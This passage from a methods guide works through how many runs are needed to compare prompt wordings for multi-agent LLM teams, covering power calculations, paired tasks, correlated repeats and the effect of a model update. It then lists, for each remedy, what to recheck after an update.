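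The number of runs depends on the smallest difference that matters. Suppose the team wants to tell a wording with 90% success from one with 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These choices correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of runs per wording:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2\,]}{(0.9-0.8)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.01} = 196.$$

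The team therefore needs about 200 runs of each wording. Twenty would be too few, since 18 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%. If the team compares ten paraphrases with the original, each comparison could produce a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk among the ten comparisons raises the requirement to about 333 runs per wording, or almost 3,700 across all eleven wordings.

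Using the same tasks for every wording can reduce this number. Suppose 11% of tasks succeed only with the better wording, 1% succeed only with the worse one, and the other 88% give the same result with both. A single comparison would then need about 92 tasks, each run once with each wording.

Repeating a few tasks many times gives less information than running the same number of different tasks, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If $m$ is the number of runs per task and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes, the effective number of runs is the total divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 tasks, ten runs of each and $\rho = 0.3$, the 200 runs give about as much information about the team's success rate on new tasks as 54 independent runs would.

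The lowest score may also be low partly by chance. If ten wordings all have a true success rate of 90% and each is run 200 times, the worst will score about 87%. The team should rerun the lowest-scoring wording and report the new result.

### After a model update

A model update can change both the success rate and the effect of wording, even if nobody edits the prompts. It affects the remedies differently, because each one leaves different text for the agents to interpret. (The same goes for a bonus for sharing, since agents only learn about the bonus by reading about it.)

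| Remedy | Where wording still matters | What to repeat after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned prompts | The instructions and the worked examples | The comparison with the untuned prompts, and the search if the advantage has gone |
| Prompts from a coordinating model | The coordinator's instructions and every prompt it writes | The check that each role receives the facts it needs |
| Filter for extreme proposals | The instruction on how to use the remaining proposals | The measurement of how often groups agree |
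| Communication controller | The requests for probabilities and evidence, and the prompt that scores new evidence | The accuracy test, and the calibration if the team relies on the guarantee |
| Questions at handoffs | The questions, and the agents' reading of the replies | The measurements of accuracy, delay and cost |
| Corrected probabilities | The request for probabilities and the explanation of how to use them | The fitting of the correction |

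When the model changes, people don't need to recheck the paraphrases, because the text is the same. But a different wording may be the worst for the new model. A practical compromise is to run every paraphrase about 50 times, then run the two lowest-scoring versions and the original 200 times each.
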